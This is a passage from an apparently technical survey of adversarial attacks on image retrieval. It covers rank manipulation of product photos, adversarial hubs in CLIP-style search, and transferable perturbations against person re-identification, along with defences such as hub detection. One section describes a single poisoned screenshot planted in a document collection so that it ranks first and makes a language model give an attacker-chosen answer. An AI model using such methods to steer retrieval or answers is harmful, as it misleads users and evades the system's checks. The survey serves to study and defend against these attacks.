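| 0.06 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The test half of the dataset has about 60,000 photographs, so 2.6% is around 1,570th place. Doubling the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.06 made no difference with five or ten queries, which suggests that something else limits the attack.

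The limit is probably geometric, because one candidate can't be close to ten scattered queries at once. If the ten query embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors, the best compromise is the direction of their average, which has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each query. An unrelated product has a similarity near zero, so the candidate ranks above almost the whole gallery. But a genuine match might have a similarity of 0.8 and would still rank above the candidate. With 100 such queries, the best similarity drops to 0.1. A candidate can therefore have an excellent normalized rank for many queries without reaching the first page for any of them.

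Pulling a candidate towards several queries also works less well if the attacker ignores the rest of the gallery. On MNIST handwritten digits, an attack that only minimized the total distance to ten queries raised candidates to 22.2% of the way down the ranking. The ranking loss, which uses the positions of other images, raised them to 17.9%. The gap was smaller with one query (3.0% versus 2.1%).

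Lowering a candidate's rank is much less sensitive to the number of queries than raising it. On Stanford Online Products with ε = 0.01, candidates fell from 1.9% of the way down the ranking to 99.7% for one query and 99.3% for ten. The attack only has to move the candidate's embedding away from those of the queries. The test made this easier by choosing queries for which the candidate already ranked near the top, so the queries were probably close to each other.

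In all these tests, the attacker knew the queries in advance. The ten-query figures therefore measure how well one image works for ten known queries, whereas a real seller would need it to work for queries they hadn't seen.

### Transfer between small networks

Zhou and colleagues measured transfer only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not on the product photographs. The next table shows results for candidates and queries altered using a small network with two convolutional layers and then fed to a ResNet-18. The white-box figures match those for a budget of 0.3, which is 30 times the smallest budget in the product tests.

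| Attack | Dataset | On the surrogate | On ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate by altering it | MNIST | 50% → 2.1% | 50% → 31.3% |
| Raise a candidate by altering it | Fashion-MNIST | 50% → 1.3% | 50% → 40.3% |
| Lower a candidate by altering it | MNIST | 2.1% → 93.9% | 2.1% → 9.3% |
| Lower a candidate by altering it | Fashion-MNIST | 1.9% → 100.0% | 1.7% → 7.7% |
| Raise a candidate by altering the query | MNIST | 50% → 6.3% | 50% → 45.4% |
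| Raise a candidate by altering the query | Fashion-MNIST | 50% → 6.4% | 50% → 49.2% |

Each gallery has 10,000 images, so a raised digit ranked around 210th on the surrogate and around 3,130th on ResNet-18. The effect on ResNet-18 is real, but no user would see an image ranked that low.

On MNIST, raised candidates kept 39% of their change in rank on an unseen network, and lowered ones kept only 8%. The layout of the gallery may explain much of the difference. Each digit accounts for about a tenth of the images, and a good network groups images of the same digit tightly. A lowered "7" can easily fall behind the other sevens, to about 10% of the way down the ranking, but it has to cross a gap before it falls behind any other digit. The transferred candidates mostly stopped near the 10% mark. A raised candidate starts among other digits and can pass a thousand images at a time by moving slightly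 closer to the query. So the percentages don't show that promotion moves embeddings farther than demotion does.

Attacks that raised a candidate's rank by altering the query transferred much less well than attacks that altered the candidate itself. The query attacks kept about a tenth of their effect on MNIST and almost none on Fashion-MNIST. However, they also had to keep the original top results in place, which the candidate attacks did not, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether it is better to perturb queries or gallery images.

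A shared architecture did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues trained the small network three times on MNIST and moved raised candidates between the copies. The change of weights alone undid about half of the attack, and the candidates ended at 23% to 28%, compared with 24% to 35% between different architectures.

### One perturbation for a whole catalogue

A seller with thousands of photographs might prefer to compute one perturbation and add it to all of them. Zhou and colleagues computed such a universal perturbation from 5% of the MNIST test images and tried it on another 5%. In the search rankings, it raised the images used to compute it from 50% to 18.1%, and the new images to 18.5%. Perturbations made for each image individually were much stronger, reaching 2.1%. The researchers suggest that the universal perturbation worked almost as well on new images because images of the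 same digit vary so little.

Lowering images worked less well on the same network. The perturbation moved the images used to compute it down the ranking from 0.6% to 9.5%, and new images from 0.7% to 9.4%. The result depended heavily on how the network was trained. On an MNIST network trained with Euclidean distances and a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs instead of triplets, a universal perturbation moved the images used to compute it from 1.9% to 94.6%, and new images from 2.0% to 79.4%.

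Only the gallery images were new. The perturbation was still specific to a chosen query and to the network used to produce it, and it was not tested on another network. It would reduce the computation a seller needs, but the seller still wouldn't know what customers will search for.

### Adversarial hubs

Embedding spaces often contain a few hubs, items unusually close to many unrelated queries. Hubs are a familiar problem in search because they keep appearing in results where they don't belong. Zhang, Fnu and colleagues (2024) create them deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*.

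Their main experiments concern multimodal retrieval, where typed captions retrieve photographs through a shared embedding space like CLIP's. The attacker collects some sample captions, scales their embeddings to length one and averages them to get a centre c. For a gallery image x, the attacker then looks for the perturbation r, within the budget, that solves

maximize cos( f(x + r), c ).

The attacker needs the network's weights and the sample captions but no knowledge of the gallery. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the researchers made hubs using 100 captions and a budget of 16/255, then tested them with 25,000 captions and a gallery of 5,000 photographs. On ImageBind, a network that handles text, images, sound and other kinds of input, one hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

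The hub mostly pushed the other results down by one place. The share of captions with the correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with it in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

### Why a hundred captions are enough

Hubs seem to contradict the earlier argument that one point can't be close to many queries. The difference is that captions are not perpendicular to each other. Suppose every pair of captions has the same cosine similarity ρ. The centre of w sampled captions then has a similarity to a new caption of

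ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/w ).

In ImageBind, the average similarity between two random captions is 0.219. With that value for ρ, the formula gives 0.22 for one sampled caption, 0.40 for ten and 0.46 for 100, and it never exceeds 0.47. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found, that larger samples brought only marginal gains.

Photographs and captions occupy rather separate regions of the embedding space, so a similarity of 0.46 is high between an image and a caption, though it would not be between two captions. A photograph and its own caption have an average similarity of only 0.311. The altered images averaged 0.392 with the captions, so they were typically closer to a caption than the photograph it described was.

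Searching with an image removes this advantage, because a query photograph can be very similar to its genuine matches. On a set of bird photographs with a gallery of 200, hubs were the top result for 5.5% of queries on ImageBind and 4.1% on OpenCLIP-ViT, a public version of CLIP built on a vision transformer. They still reached the top ten for 88% and 91% of queries, respectively. As in the product tests, they ranked above most unrelated images but not the best matches. Reaching the top ten is also much easier in a gallery of 200 than in a shop with millions of products.

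Hubs are less effective when the sample used to make them doesn't resemble the real queries. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for the MS COCO test from other datasets' captions. Hubs made from MS COCO's own captions were the top result for 85.1% of queries, compared with 35.8% for hubs made from video captions, 10.6% for captions of sounds, and 4.8% for descriptions from the bird dataset. A seller with the right network and a reasonable idea of how customers write could therefore do considerable damage without knowing any actual queries.

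### Hubs on networks the attacker does not have

Zhang and colleagues measured transfer by computing hubs on three networks together and testing them on a fourth. OpenCLIP-RN50 is a version of CLIP that uses a ResNet-50, and AudioCLIP adds sound to CLIP.

| Attacked model | Top result, white-box | Top result, transfer | Median place of the transferred hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 1 |
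| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 597 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 764 |

The two successes are less surprising because ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT were each attacked using surrogates that included the other. ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP-ViT's core visual encoder, which embeds images, and the two networks have nearly identical clean scores. The researchers attribute the transfer to similar architecture, but shared training could also explain it, and results from this pair can't distinguish between the two explanations. The test is also closer to a white-box attack than to an attack on an unfamiliar network.

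On AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, the transferred hubs came first for at most two captions in a thousand, but these failures look milder in normalized rank. The hubs' median places correspond to normalized ranks of about 12% and 15%, better than any transferred candidate in the MNIST tests. A random image would have a median place of about 2,500, so the hubs did move towards the captions.

Sending images to the attacked network and using its outputs to refine the hub worked somewhat better on these two models. After up to 100,000 attempts per hub, the top-result rates were 4.6% and 5.0%. This attack needs similarity scores or embeddings, which an ordinary search page doesn't provide.

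Later attacks on image-text retrieval transfer better, but they still work less well on unseen models than on the surrogate. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports an attack on text-to-image search whose success rate rose from 25.18% to 33.40% when the surrogate was a convolutional CLIP and the attacked model was TCL, another image-text network. The attack only had to spoil the correct match, whereas a hub has to rank first for unrelated captions, so the attack's higher success rate fits the idea that moving an embedding away from its original position transfers better than moving it to a chosen target. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several universal attacks and finds that all of them lose much of their effect on unseen models and datasets.

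### Correcting for hubs

Search engineers already have ways to reduce natural hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalization, which keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of gallery images that are close to too many of them. If s is an image's similarity to the current query and p₁, p₂, … are its similarities to the closest queries in the bank, its corrected score is

exp(βs) / Σ exp(βpₖ),

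where β sets the strength of the correction. The system applies it only when the top result is an image that has already come first for some query in the bank.

Suppose β is 20 and the sum covers ten bank queries. A universal hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the current query and to all ten bank queries, so its corrected score is 0.1. The correct photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to the current query but only 0.20 to each bank query, so its corrected score is 0.9 and it ranks above the hub. In the MS COCO test, the correction reduced the universal hubs' top-result rate from 85.1% to zero.

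A hub made for one concept, by contrast, might have a similarity of 0.39 to captions about outdoor adventures and 0.20 to the queries in the bank. Its corrected score is then about 4.5, and it easily beats the correct photograph. If it never comes first for a query in the bank, it may not trigger the correction at all, and the system then treats it like any photograph that suits a particular topic.

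In the experiments, hubs aimed at clusters of related captions were the top result for all of their intended captions without the correction and for 95.3% with it. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word were the top result for only 28.6% without the correction and 22.9% with it, probably because captions that share a word can be about quite different things. The attacker appears to have computed each hub from the same captions used to test it, so these rates might be lower for captions worded differently. Still, concept-specific hubs suit a seller better than universal ones, since people searching for gardens may notice a phone in their results but few will buy it.

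The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to update it whenever the gallery changes. A version that needs less computation left universal hubs in first place for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%.

A defender can instead look for hubs directly. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs many sample queries and flags items that appear unusually often or across unusually varied topics. It found 90% of adversarial hubs when it flagged 0.2% of the items, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%. Scanning each topic separately also caught targeted hubs that a scan of the whole gallery missed. However, flagging 0.2% of a million-image gallery would leave 2,000 images for someone to review.

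### A poisoned page in a document collection

Some question-answering systems store each page of a document as a screenshot. They find the pages that best match a typed question and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, inserted a single altered page into such a collection. They designed the page to rank first and make the language model give an answer the attacker chose.

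They attacked CLIP-L, a large version of CLIP, and two newer networks designed for document search, ColPali and GME. The collection had 1,000 pages, and the budget was 8/255. The table shows how often the altered page came first. The ranges cover three language models, and the tests on all queries used questions held back from the attacker.

| Embedding network | One known query | Five similar known queries | All queries |
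|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, white-box | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| GME, white-box | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |
| ColPali, white-box | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| Any of the three, as an unseen model | 0% | Not reported | 0% |

Success fell quickly on GME and ColPali as the number of queries grew, but not on CLIP-L. The researchers' plots of the embeddings suggest this is because CLIP-L keeps text and images clearly apart, while the two newer networks mix them. Only some networks have the separation that lets one photograph outrank the correct match for thousands of captions, and newer ones may not.

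Transfer failed completely when neither the embedding network nor the language model was among the surrogates. The altered page did not reach the top five, whether the attacker used one pair of surrogates or several. Including the attacked network among several surrogates was not always enough either, since the page came first for only 7% of held-back questions when that network was CLIP-L. These attacks also had to control the answer, which may have made retrieval harder, and each setting used only five starting images. The tests could have missed a transfer rate of a few percent, but not one close to the white-box rate.

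An attacker who has ColPali's weights and can make visible changes to a screenshot can promote it in search results. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval alone in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*. One altered screenshot reached the top ten for 26.4% of new queries on ColPali and 41.9% on DSE, another screenshot retriever. These queries resembled the ones used to compute the attack. Some alterations left noticeable marks or made the page look blurry. Another method shrank the page and changed only a margin around it. A seller could use such a border without altering the picture of the product.

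### The risk to deployed search

Zhou and colleagues cite transfer as evidence that practical black-box attacks are possible, and Zhang and colleagues describe hubs as a threat to production systems. The transfer figures support these claims mainly for systems built on an encoder that the attacker has or can closely imitate. Such systems may be common, since CLIP-L was downloaded 7.2 million times in one month of 2025, according to Shereen and colleagues. A seller who correctly guesses which public network a system uses is in much the same position as a white-box attacker.

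The test closest to real-world use was on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application runs on a proprietary variant of CLIP, and Zhang and colleagues had only public versions. Their hubs were the top result for 7.5% of image queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The gallery was again the set of 200 bird photographs, so a randomly ranked image would have reached the top five for 2.5% of queries. The result shows that hubs made with one network can still rank highly when the search uses a moderately different, related network, at least in a very small gallery.

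An attacker who controls the query has an easier task than a seller who alters a photograph, which has to work for many searches and against all the genuine matches. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) altered medical images submitted as queries to steer retrieval towards a chosen false diagnosis. Using several surrogates, and without the attacked system's weights, it reports an average success rate above 90% under suitable settings. The attack needed to influence only one search at a time and could aim at any text describing the diagnosis.

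The cases of poisoned retrieval in real products that Habler and colleagues cite also involved documents with crafted text, such as one that misled Microsoft's Copilot, rather than faint pixel changes. Readable content may be the more practical route for images too. Shereen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary commercial model, to create a page for one known question, and the page came first in every trial on CLIP-L and GME and in 60% of trials on ColPali. The researchers attribute this partly to the text in the pictures, which the embedding networks can read. The method required no surrogate model, but when it targeted groups of five questions, the pages came first only about 1% of the time.

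## Attacks on person re-identification across camera datasets and architectures

An attacker on person re-identification usually alters the query image and must do so without knowing much about the system. The cameras record new people, often in light and from angles that the attacker's images don't cover, and the system's operator has little reason to disclose which model compares the pictures. New cameras also reduce the accuracy of the models under attack, which scored low on unaltered VIPeR queries in Bian and colleagues' tests.

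Researchers therefore often change the people, cameras and architecture in a single test. They also can't assume that the queries have class labels. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), which extends a classifier attack to re-identification, uses the network's predicted labels instead of true ones.

### A generator trained against one network

*Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* reports the first widely cited transfer results. Its attack trains a generator against AlignedReID with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

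The generator also has to fool a discriminator with three branches, which receive the image at full size, at a quarter of its area and at a sixteenth. Later layers combine the branches' features in stages. A discriminator that uses both fine texture and overall shape is meant to push the generator towards general patterns, which should transfer better than patterns specific to AlignedReID.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy in percent. The white-box column uses a generator trained against the attacked model, and the transfer column uses one trained against the surrogate.

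| Attacked model | Surrogate | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID on CUHK03 | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 61.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| AlignedReID on Market-1501 | AlignedReID on CUHK03 | 91.8 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| PCB on Market-1501 | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 88.6 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| HACNN on Market-1501 | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 90.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| LSRO on Market-1501 | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 89.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 |
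| HACNN on CUHK03 | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| LSRO on DukeMTMC | AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 72.0 | 0.7 | 19.4 |

The Mis-Ranking paper's claim that the cross-dataset attack is almost as good as the white-box one holds on CUHK03, where the transferred generator did 94% of the white-box damage, but not on Market-1501, where it did only 64%. The models were also weakest on CUHK03 before the attack, so a modest shift of the query may have been enough to lose the correct match there.

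In a third cross-dataset test, from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC, AlignedReID scored 17.7% after the attack. The paper gives no clean score for AlignedReID on DukeMTMC, but the four other networks it tested there scored between 71% and 77% on clean queries and at most 1.2% after white-box attacks. The transferred attack was therefore strong, but probably weaker than a white-box attack would have been.

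The results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that the vulnerability comes from flaws in the networks rather than differences between datasets. Attacks retained 68% to 85% of their white-box damage on Market-1501 when only the architecture changed, and 64% or 94%, depending on the direction of transfer, when only the dataset changed.

The researchers found no public re-identification service to attack, so they tried a Baidu service that describes people's clothing and belongings. It did not detect the backpacks in several photographs altered with perturbation budgets of 20 to 40 steps. These were selected examples from a different task, and the budgets were large enough that noise alone could cause some errors.

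### Smoother perturbations

Ding and colleagues' attack, which later papers call MUAP, uses one perturbation for all queries. It combines two ideas, and the published results let readers judge each one separately.

A list-wise loss directly lowers the average precision of each query. Like rank, average precision changes in jumps, so the loss approximates it by sorting the gallery distances into bins and splitting each image's count between the two nearest bins.

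The other idea is a penalty on roughness. For an altered image q + u, they add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

R = Σ [ (horizontal difference)² + (vertical difference)² ].

The attacker minimizes the list-wise loss plus 10 times the penalty R, which uses no information about any network. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, which contribute 0.0008 to R. Adding 0.03 to all three leaves the contribution unchanged, while changing them by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03 raises it to 0.0032. Both changes use the same budget, but the smooth one has the lower penalty.

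Ding and colleagues tested five architectures as both surrogates and attacked models, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The next table gives the average share of mAP that the attacks removed from models trained on DukeMTMC. Where the surrogates were trained on a different dataset, that dataset was MSMT17.

| Difference between surrogate and attacked model | Class loss | List-wise loss | List-wise loss with penalty |
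|---|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 84% | 99% | 94% |
| Training data | 52% | 64% | 89% |
| Architecture | 36% | 47% | 81% |
| Both | 28% | 32% | 82% |

The list-wise loss clearly beat the class loss in white-box tests, but most of its advantage disappeared when both the architecture and the training data changed. The class loss did better in 8 of the 20 pairings behind the bottom row. The roughness penalty made the attack a few points weaker in the white-box case and 50 points stronger in the hardest case. For transfer, the shape of the perturbation mattered far more than the choice between a ranking loss and a class loss.

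Ding and colleagues suggest that fine, irregular pixel changes exploit details of one network, while smoother changes follow structures found in natural images. The penalized perturbations from different networks look alike, and each contains a faint human silhouette. This explanation also fits Tolias and colleagues' finding that blurring can make an attack survive resizing.

This attack also works on video, where the system averages its features over several frames. Ding and colleagues added the same perturbation to every frame of MARS, a video dataset. A perturbation from a ResNet50 cut a DenseNet121's mAP by 45% without the penalty and by 87% with it. On SeResNet50, a ResNet variant, the reductions were 10% and 47%.

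These numbers are considerably lower in a later test. When Bian and colleagues recomputed the attack on one ResNet-50 trained on DukeMTMC, it removed 48.1% of mAP from eight other models trained on Market-1501. They used a budget of 8/255, and budget size strongly affects this attack. In one of Ding and colleagues' own cross-model tests at 6/255, the best result with the squared penalty alone was 47%. The later test also attacked a more varied set of models. Ding and colleagues trained their five networks with a single recipe, while Bian and colleagues' eight models have different designs and include two transformers.

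### Learning from several datasets

*Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues) introduced MetaAttack, which uses two datasets to compute a universal perturbation designed to work on more than one set of cameras. It updates the perturbation on one dataset, tests the update on the other, and uses the gradients from both steps. Computer-generated pedestrians from the PersonX dataset replace some of the real images.

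An attack's success across datasets may be a poor predictor of its success across architectures, as MetaAttack shows. In Bian and colleagues' cross-dataset test on IDE, a plain ResNet-50, MetaAttack lowered mAP from 75.5 to 4.2, more than any other attack. On eight other architectures trained on the same DukeMTMC images as the surrogate, it removed only 24.6% of mAP.

With Market-1501 models and queries, MetaAttack lowered the mAP of BOT, which is also built on a ResNet, from 85.4 to 26.3. The mAP of LSRO, a DenseNet, fell only from 77.2 to 68.6, and that of TransReID, a transformer, from 86.6 to 80.0. Exposure to more cameras evidently helped the perturbation generalize across pedestrians, but the attack remained much less effective on networks outside the ResNet family.

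Bian and colleagues tested only MetaAttack's pixel perturbation. The later version in *Towards Robust Person Re Identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* adds a colour distortion that imitates differences between cameras and is meant to work on unseen types of model. These figures may therefore understate the strength of the full attack. *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (2023) uses meta-learning over several datasets to train a generator that makes a separate perturbation for each image.

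### A generator that practises transfer

Bian and colleagues' own attack makes the generator practise on changes of both network and dataset. Its three surrogates are IDE, the part-based network PCB and a vision transformer, and its training images come from three datasets. Each round of training contains five practice tasks with the following steps:

1. The attacker picks two different surrogates, A and B, and a batch of images from each of two different datasets.
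2. The generator alters the first batch. The attacker measures how far the embeddings move in A, and uses the gradient to make a trial copy of the generator with slightly better weights.
3. The trial generator alters the second batch, and the attacker measures how far the embeddings move in B.
4. The attacker discards the trial copy and uses the result from B to update the original generator.

If θ stands for the generator's weights, L_A and L_B for the losses on the two surrogates, and η and α for step sizes, the updates are

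θ′ = θ − η∇L_A(θ)

θ ← θ − α∇L_B(θ′), averaged over the five tasks.

The losses decrease as the embeddings move farther, and they include a term for fooling a discriminator. This generator is trained so that what it learns from A also works on B, whereas an ordinary generator is trained to do more damage to its surrogate model.

Two additions make step 3 harder. The first is random erasing. The attacker divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide and, four times out of five, deletes the perturbation from a fifth of them, which is about 26 of the 128 squares in a 256-by-128-pixel image. Different networks rely on different parts of a person, so a generator that concentrates the perturbation on the shoulders, for example, may fail against a network that relies on the legs. Random erasing makes that strategy unreliable during training.

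The second addition imitates networks trained on other cameras. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each internal activation f:

f̂ = γ(f − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of that activation in the training images, while γ and β are learned constants. A network trained on different images would have different μ and σ. Bian and colleagues therefore also compute these statistics for the first batch's dataset and mix them with B's own in random proportions.

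If an activation of 4 reaches a normalization layer where μ = 1 and σ = 2, the output is 1.5, ignoring γ and β. Averaging these statistics with those of another dataset, where μ = 3 and σ = 2, gives μ = 2 and σ = 2, and the output falls to 1. The generator has to displace embeddings despite such shifts. The method only adjusts existing layers, so it can imitate some effects of different training data but not a network whose weights detect different features.

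In the cross-model and dataset setting, a generator trained on one surrogate and one dataset removed 40.2% of mAP. Training with practice tasks over three surrogates and three datasets raised this to 64.5%. Adding random erasing raised it to 66.7%, and adding mixed statistics raised it to 69.6%. In the hardest setting, with VIPeR queries, the full attack removed 51.3%. The full attack took 11.2 hours to train, compared with 4.0 hours for the simple generator, but both generators run equally fast.

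### Attacking clothes and hairstyles through text

AP-Attack, from *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, is designed to change what a person appears to be wearing. It relies on CLIP's shared embedding space for images and text, and on the fact that the same few attributes can describe every pedestrian image.

The attacker starts with a sentence that has five blanks, for upper-body clothes, lower-body clothes, hairstyle, shoes and anything the person is carrying. Five small networks each convert CLIP's embedding of an image into a vector that fills one blank as a made-up word. The networks are trained, with CLIP kept fixed, to make the completed sentence match images of the right person better than images of others. As a check, the researchers compared the vectors with a list of ordinary words, and in their examples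 the closest words described the person correctly.

A generator then learns to alter the image so that these made-up words change. For one attribute, let s be the clean image's word, s′ the altered image's word, and n the least similar word among the other images in the batch. The loss is

L = [ ‖s′ − n‖ − ‖s′ − s‖ + α ]₊,

where α is a margin, as in the mis-ranking loss. If the clean image shows a red coat and the least similar upper-body word describes a white T-shirt, the generator moves the altered image's coat towards the T-shirt. The attacker adds up this loss over the five attributes and includes a similar loss on the embedding of an ordinary surrogate, IDE.

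The AP-Attack paper reports that, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack removed 89.4% of mAP from the eight other architectures when they shared the surrogate's training data, and 72.4% when the training data and queries also changed. On three more IDE networks, trained on MSMT17, Market-1501 and CUHK03, it removed 89.9%, slightly less than MetaAttack's 93.5%. The paper gives no results for queries from a dataset other than the one the attacked model was trained on, so it has no figure to compare with Bian and colleagues' 51.3%.

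### More surrogates or a better objective

Both of these attacks have better objectives than their predecessors, but they also use more surrogates. Work by Bian and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two effects. They retrained several attacks on their own three surrogates and three datasets but without the practice tasks, a setup they call ensemble training. The table shows the mDR over the eight other architectures.

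| Attack | Cross-model and dataset, one surrogate | Cross-model and dataset, ensemble | Cross-model, dataset and test, one surrogate | Cross-model, dataset and test, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack | 22.3% | 46.9% | 13.9% | 28.9% |
| Mis-Ranking | 43.8% | 59.1% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| MUAP | 48.1% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Bian and colleagues' generator, no practice tasks | 40.2% | 64.0% | Not reported | 46.8% |
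| Bian and colleagues' full attack | Not applicable | 69.6% | Not applicable | 51.3% |

The extra surrogates and datasets account for about 24 of the 29 points that Bian and colleagues' generator gained in the cross-model and dataset setting. Learning through practice tasks accounts for at most 6 points and possibly less, because practice tasks alone reached 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for ensemble training. If the ensemble version did not use random erasing and mixed statistics, those two additions explain nearly all of the remaining gain.

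The full attack beat ensemble training in all six settings, by 2.7 to 5.6 points. The choice of objective also still matters when resources are equal, as MetaAttack's 46.9% shows. But extra resources don't always help. In the hardest setting, MUAP did slightly worse with the ensemble, perhaps because a single perturbation for all images can't easily be made to work against several networks.

Training against a single architecture also helps when the attacker knows which one the target uses. On an IDE network trained on Market-1501, MetaAttack reduced mAP to 4.2 when trained on IDE alone but only to 20.2 when trained on an ensemble. Even Bian and colleagues' full attack reduced it only to 10.8. An attacker who is fairly sure that the target uses a ResNet-50 would do better with a ResNet-50 surrogate than with a varied set of surrogates.

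Bian and colleagues added the surrogates and datasets at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. MetaAttack used several datasets but failed on other architectures, which suggests that the variety of networks matters more than the variety of datasets when the architecture is unknown.

AP-Attack's gain has a similar explanation. The attack uses a copy of CLIP-ReID, a transformer adapted from CLIP for re-identification, that was trained on DukeMTMC. This model is therefore a second surrogate, and it also benefits from CLIP's earlier training on 400 million image-caption pairs.

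| Features attacked | mDR |
|---|---|
| IDE only | 40.3% |
| IDE and CLIP's image embedding | 63.6% |
| IDE and one text embedding for the whole person | 66.2% |
| IDE and five separate attributes | 72.4% |

Adding CLIP's image embedding without any text gives 23 of the 32 points gained. Using five attributes instead gives 9 points more, a larger gain than practice tasks brought over ensemble training.

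The version in the top row pulls the embedding towards the least similar image as well as pushing it away from the original, yet it did no better than Bian and colleagues' generator, which only pushes it away and scored 40.2%. The two papers report the same average mAP of 45.8 for these baselines, so the figures may come from a single experiment.

### Transformers and models built on CLIP

TransReID and PAT, the two vision transformers among the eight models tested, consistently lost less accuracy than the others. The following table gives the share of mAP that the attacks removed in the cross-model and dataset setting.

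| Attack | Six convolutional models | TransReID | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues' generator, IDE as the only surrogate | 48% | 21% | 20% |
| Bian and colleagues' full attack | 76% | 56% | 48% |
| AP-Attack | 79% | 56% | 55% |

Some of this resistance comes from the attacker's choice of surrogate. The two stronger attacks both included a transformer among their surrogates, and each did more than twice as much damage to TransReID as the generator whose only surrogate was a ResNet. An unfamiliar architecture is a less likely explanation for the remaining gap. When Bian and colleagues attacked models with the same three architectures as their surrogates, but trained on Market-1501, IDE lost 86% of its mAP and the vision transformer lost only 56%.

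The resistance was also much weaker when the attacked model was trained on the same people as the surrogates. In that case, the full attack lowered TransReID's mAP from 79.6 to 13.8. Transformers therefore seem to resist best when they are trained on data that the attacker doesn't have. *RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) likewise credits vision transformers with some resistance but notes that attacks designed for them still succeed.

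CLIP-ReID resisted Bian and colleagues' attack relatively well. Its mAP fell from 89.6 to 46.8, and its rank-1 accuracy from 95.5% to 53.7%, so more than half of the altered queries still returned the right person first. AP-Attack lowered the same model's mAP to 32.7 and its rank-1 accuracy to 40.8%. This second test was easier for the attacker than it appears, because AP-Attack's generator was trained against another CLIP-ReID network, which had the same architecture as the attacked model but different training images.

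High clean accuracy alone did not make a model resistant. PASS, which learns partly from unlabelled images, had the highest clean mAP of any model in these tests, at 92.2, but its mAP fell to 15.9 under Bian and colleagues' attack and to 12.1 under AP-Attack.

### Infrared cameras

Many surveillance cameras switch to infrared at night, so some systems match colour images with infrared ones. Colour is useless for that comparison, so a perturbation that works by changing the apparent colour of clothes should transfer badly to these systems. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to attack them together with ordinary systems in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*.

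Their surrogate takes a visible, a near-infrared and a thermal image of each person and processes them in three separate branches before combining the features. The attacker trains one generator for each kind of image, using three objectives:

- Each generator displaces the features in its own branch before the network combines them.
- The attacker also feeds visible images into the near-infrared branch and near-infrared images into the visible one, and displaces those features. This imitates a system that has to ignore whatever is peculiar to one kind of camera.
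- The generators push the features away from the person's average position in all three branches, so that an altered image doesn't merely move to another spot that the network still associates with the same person.

The budget was 8/255. The table compares the share of mAP removed with the best result from attacks designed for one kind of system.

| Query and gallery | Clean mAP | Modality Unified Attack | Best specialized attack |
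|---|---|---|---|
| Visible query, visible gallery | 76.7 | 55.9% | 48.1% |
| Visible query, near-infrared gallery | 60.1 | 24.4% | 30.1% |
| Near-infrared query, visible gallery | 56.4 | 49.0% | 52.8% |
| All three kinds in both | 61.4 | 62.7% | None available |

Attacks designed for visible images removed only 10% to 16% of mAP when the gallery was near-infrared, which supports the idea that they depend on colour. Feeding images into the wrong branch raised the share of mAP that the new attack removed in this search from 10.4% to 24.1%. It also lowered the share removed in ordinary visible search from 55.1% to 48.2%, but adding a term that applies the third objective to these crossed features reversed that drop.

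Altering a near-infrared query did about twice as much damage as altering a visible one, for both the new attack and the specialized ones. The 62.7% in the bottom row comes from an easier test, because the surrogate and attacked models were all trained on RGBNT201, the only dataset with all three kinds of image that Bian and colleagues could use. The attacker also altered all three images of each person. In the other rows, the attacked models were trained on different data from the surrogate.

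### Visible patches

All these attacks require access to the digital image after the camera has taken it. Someone trying to evade a camera would have to wear the perturbation. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) raises this objection to earlier universal perturbations for infrared matching and uses printable patches instead.

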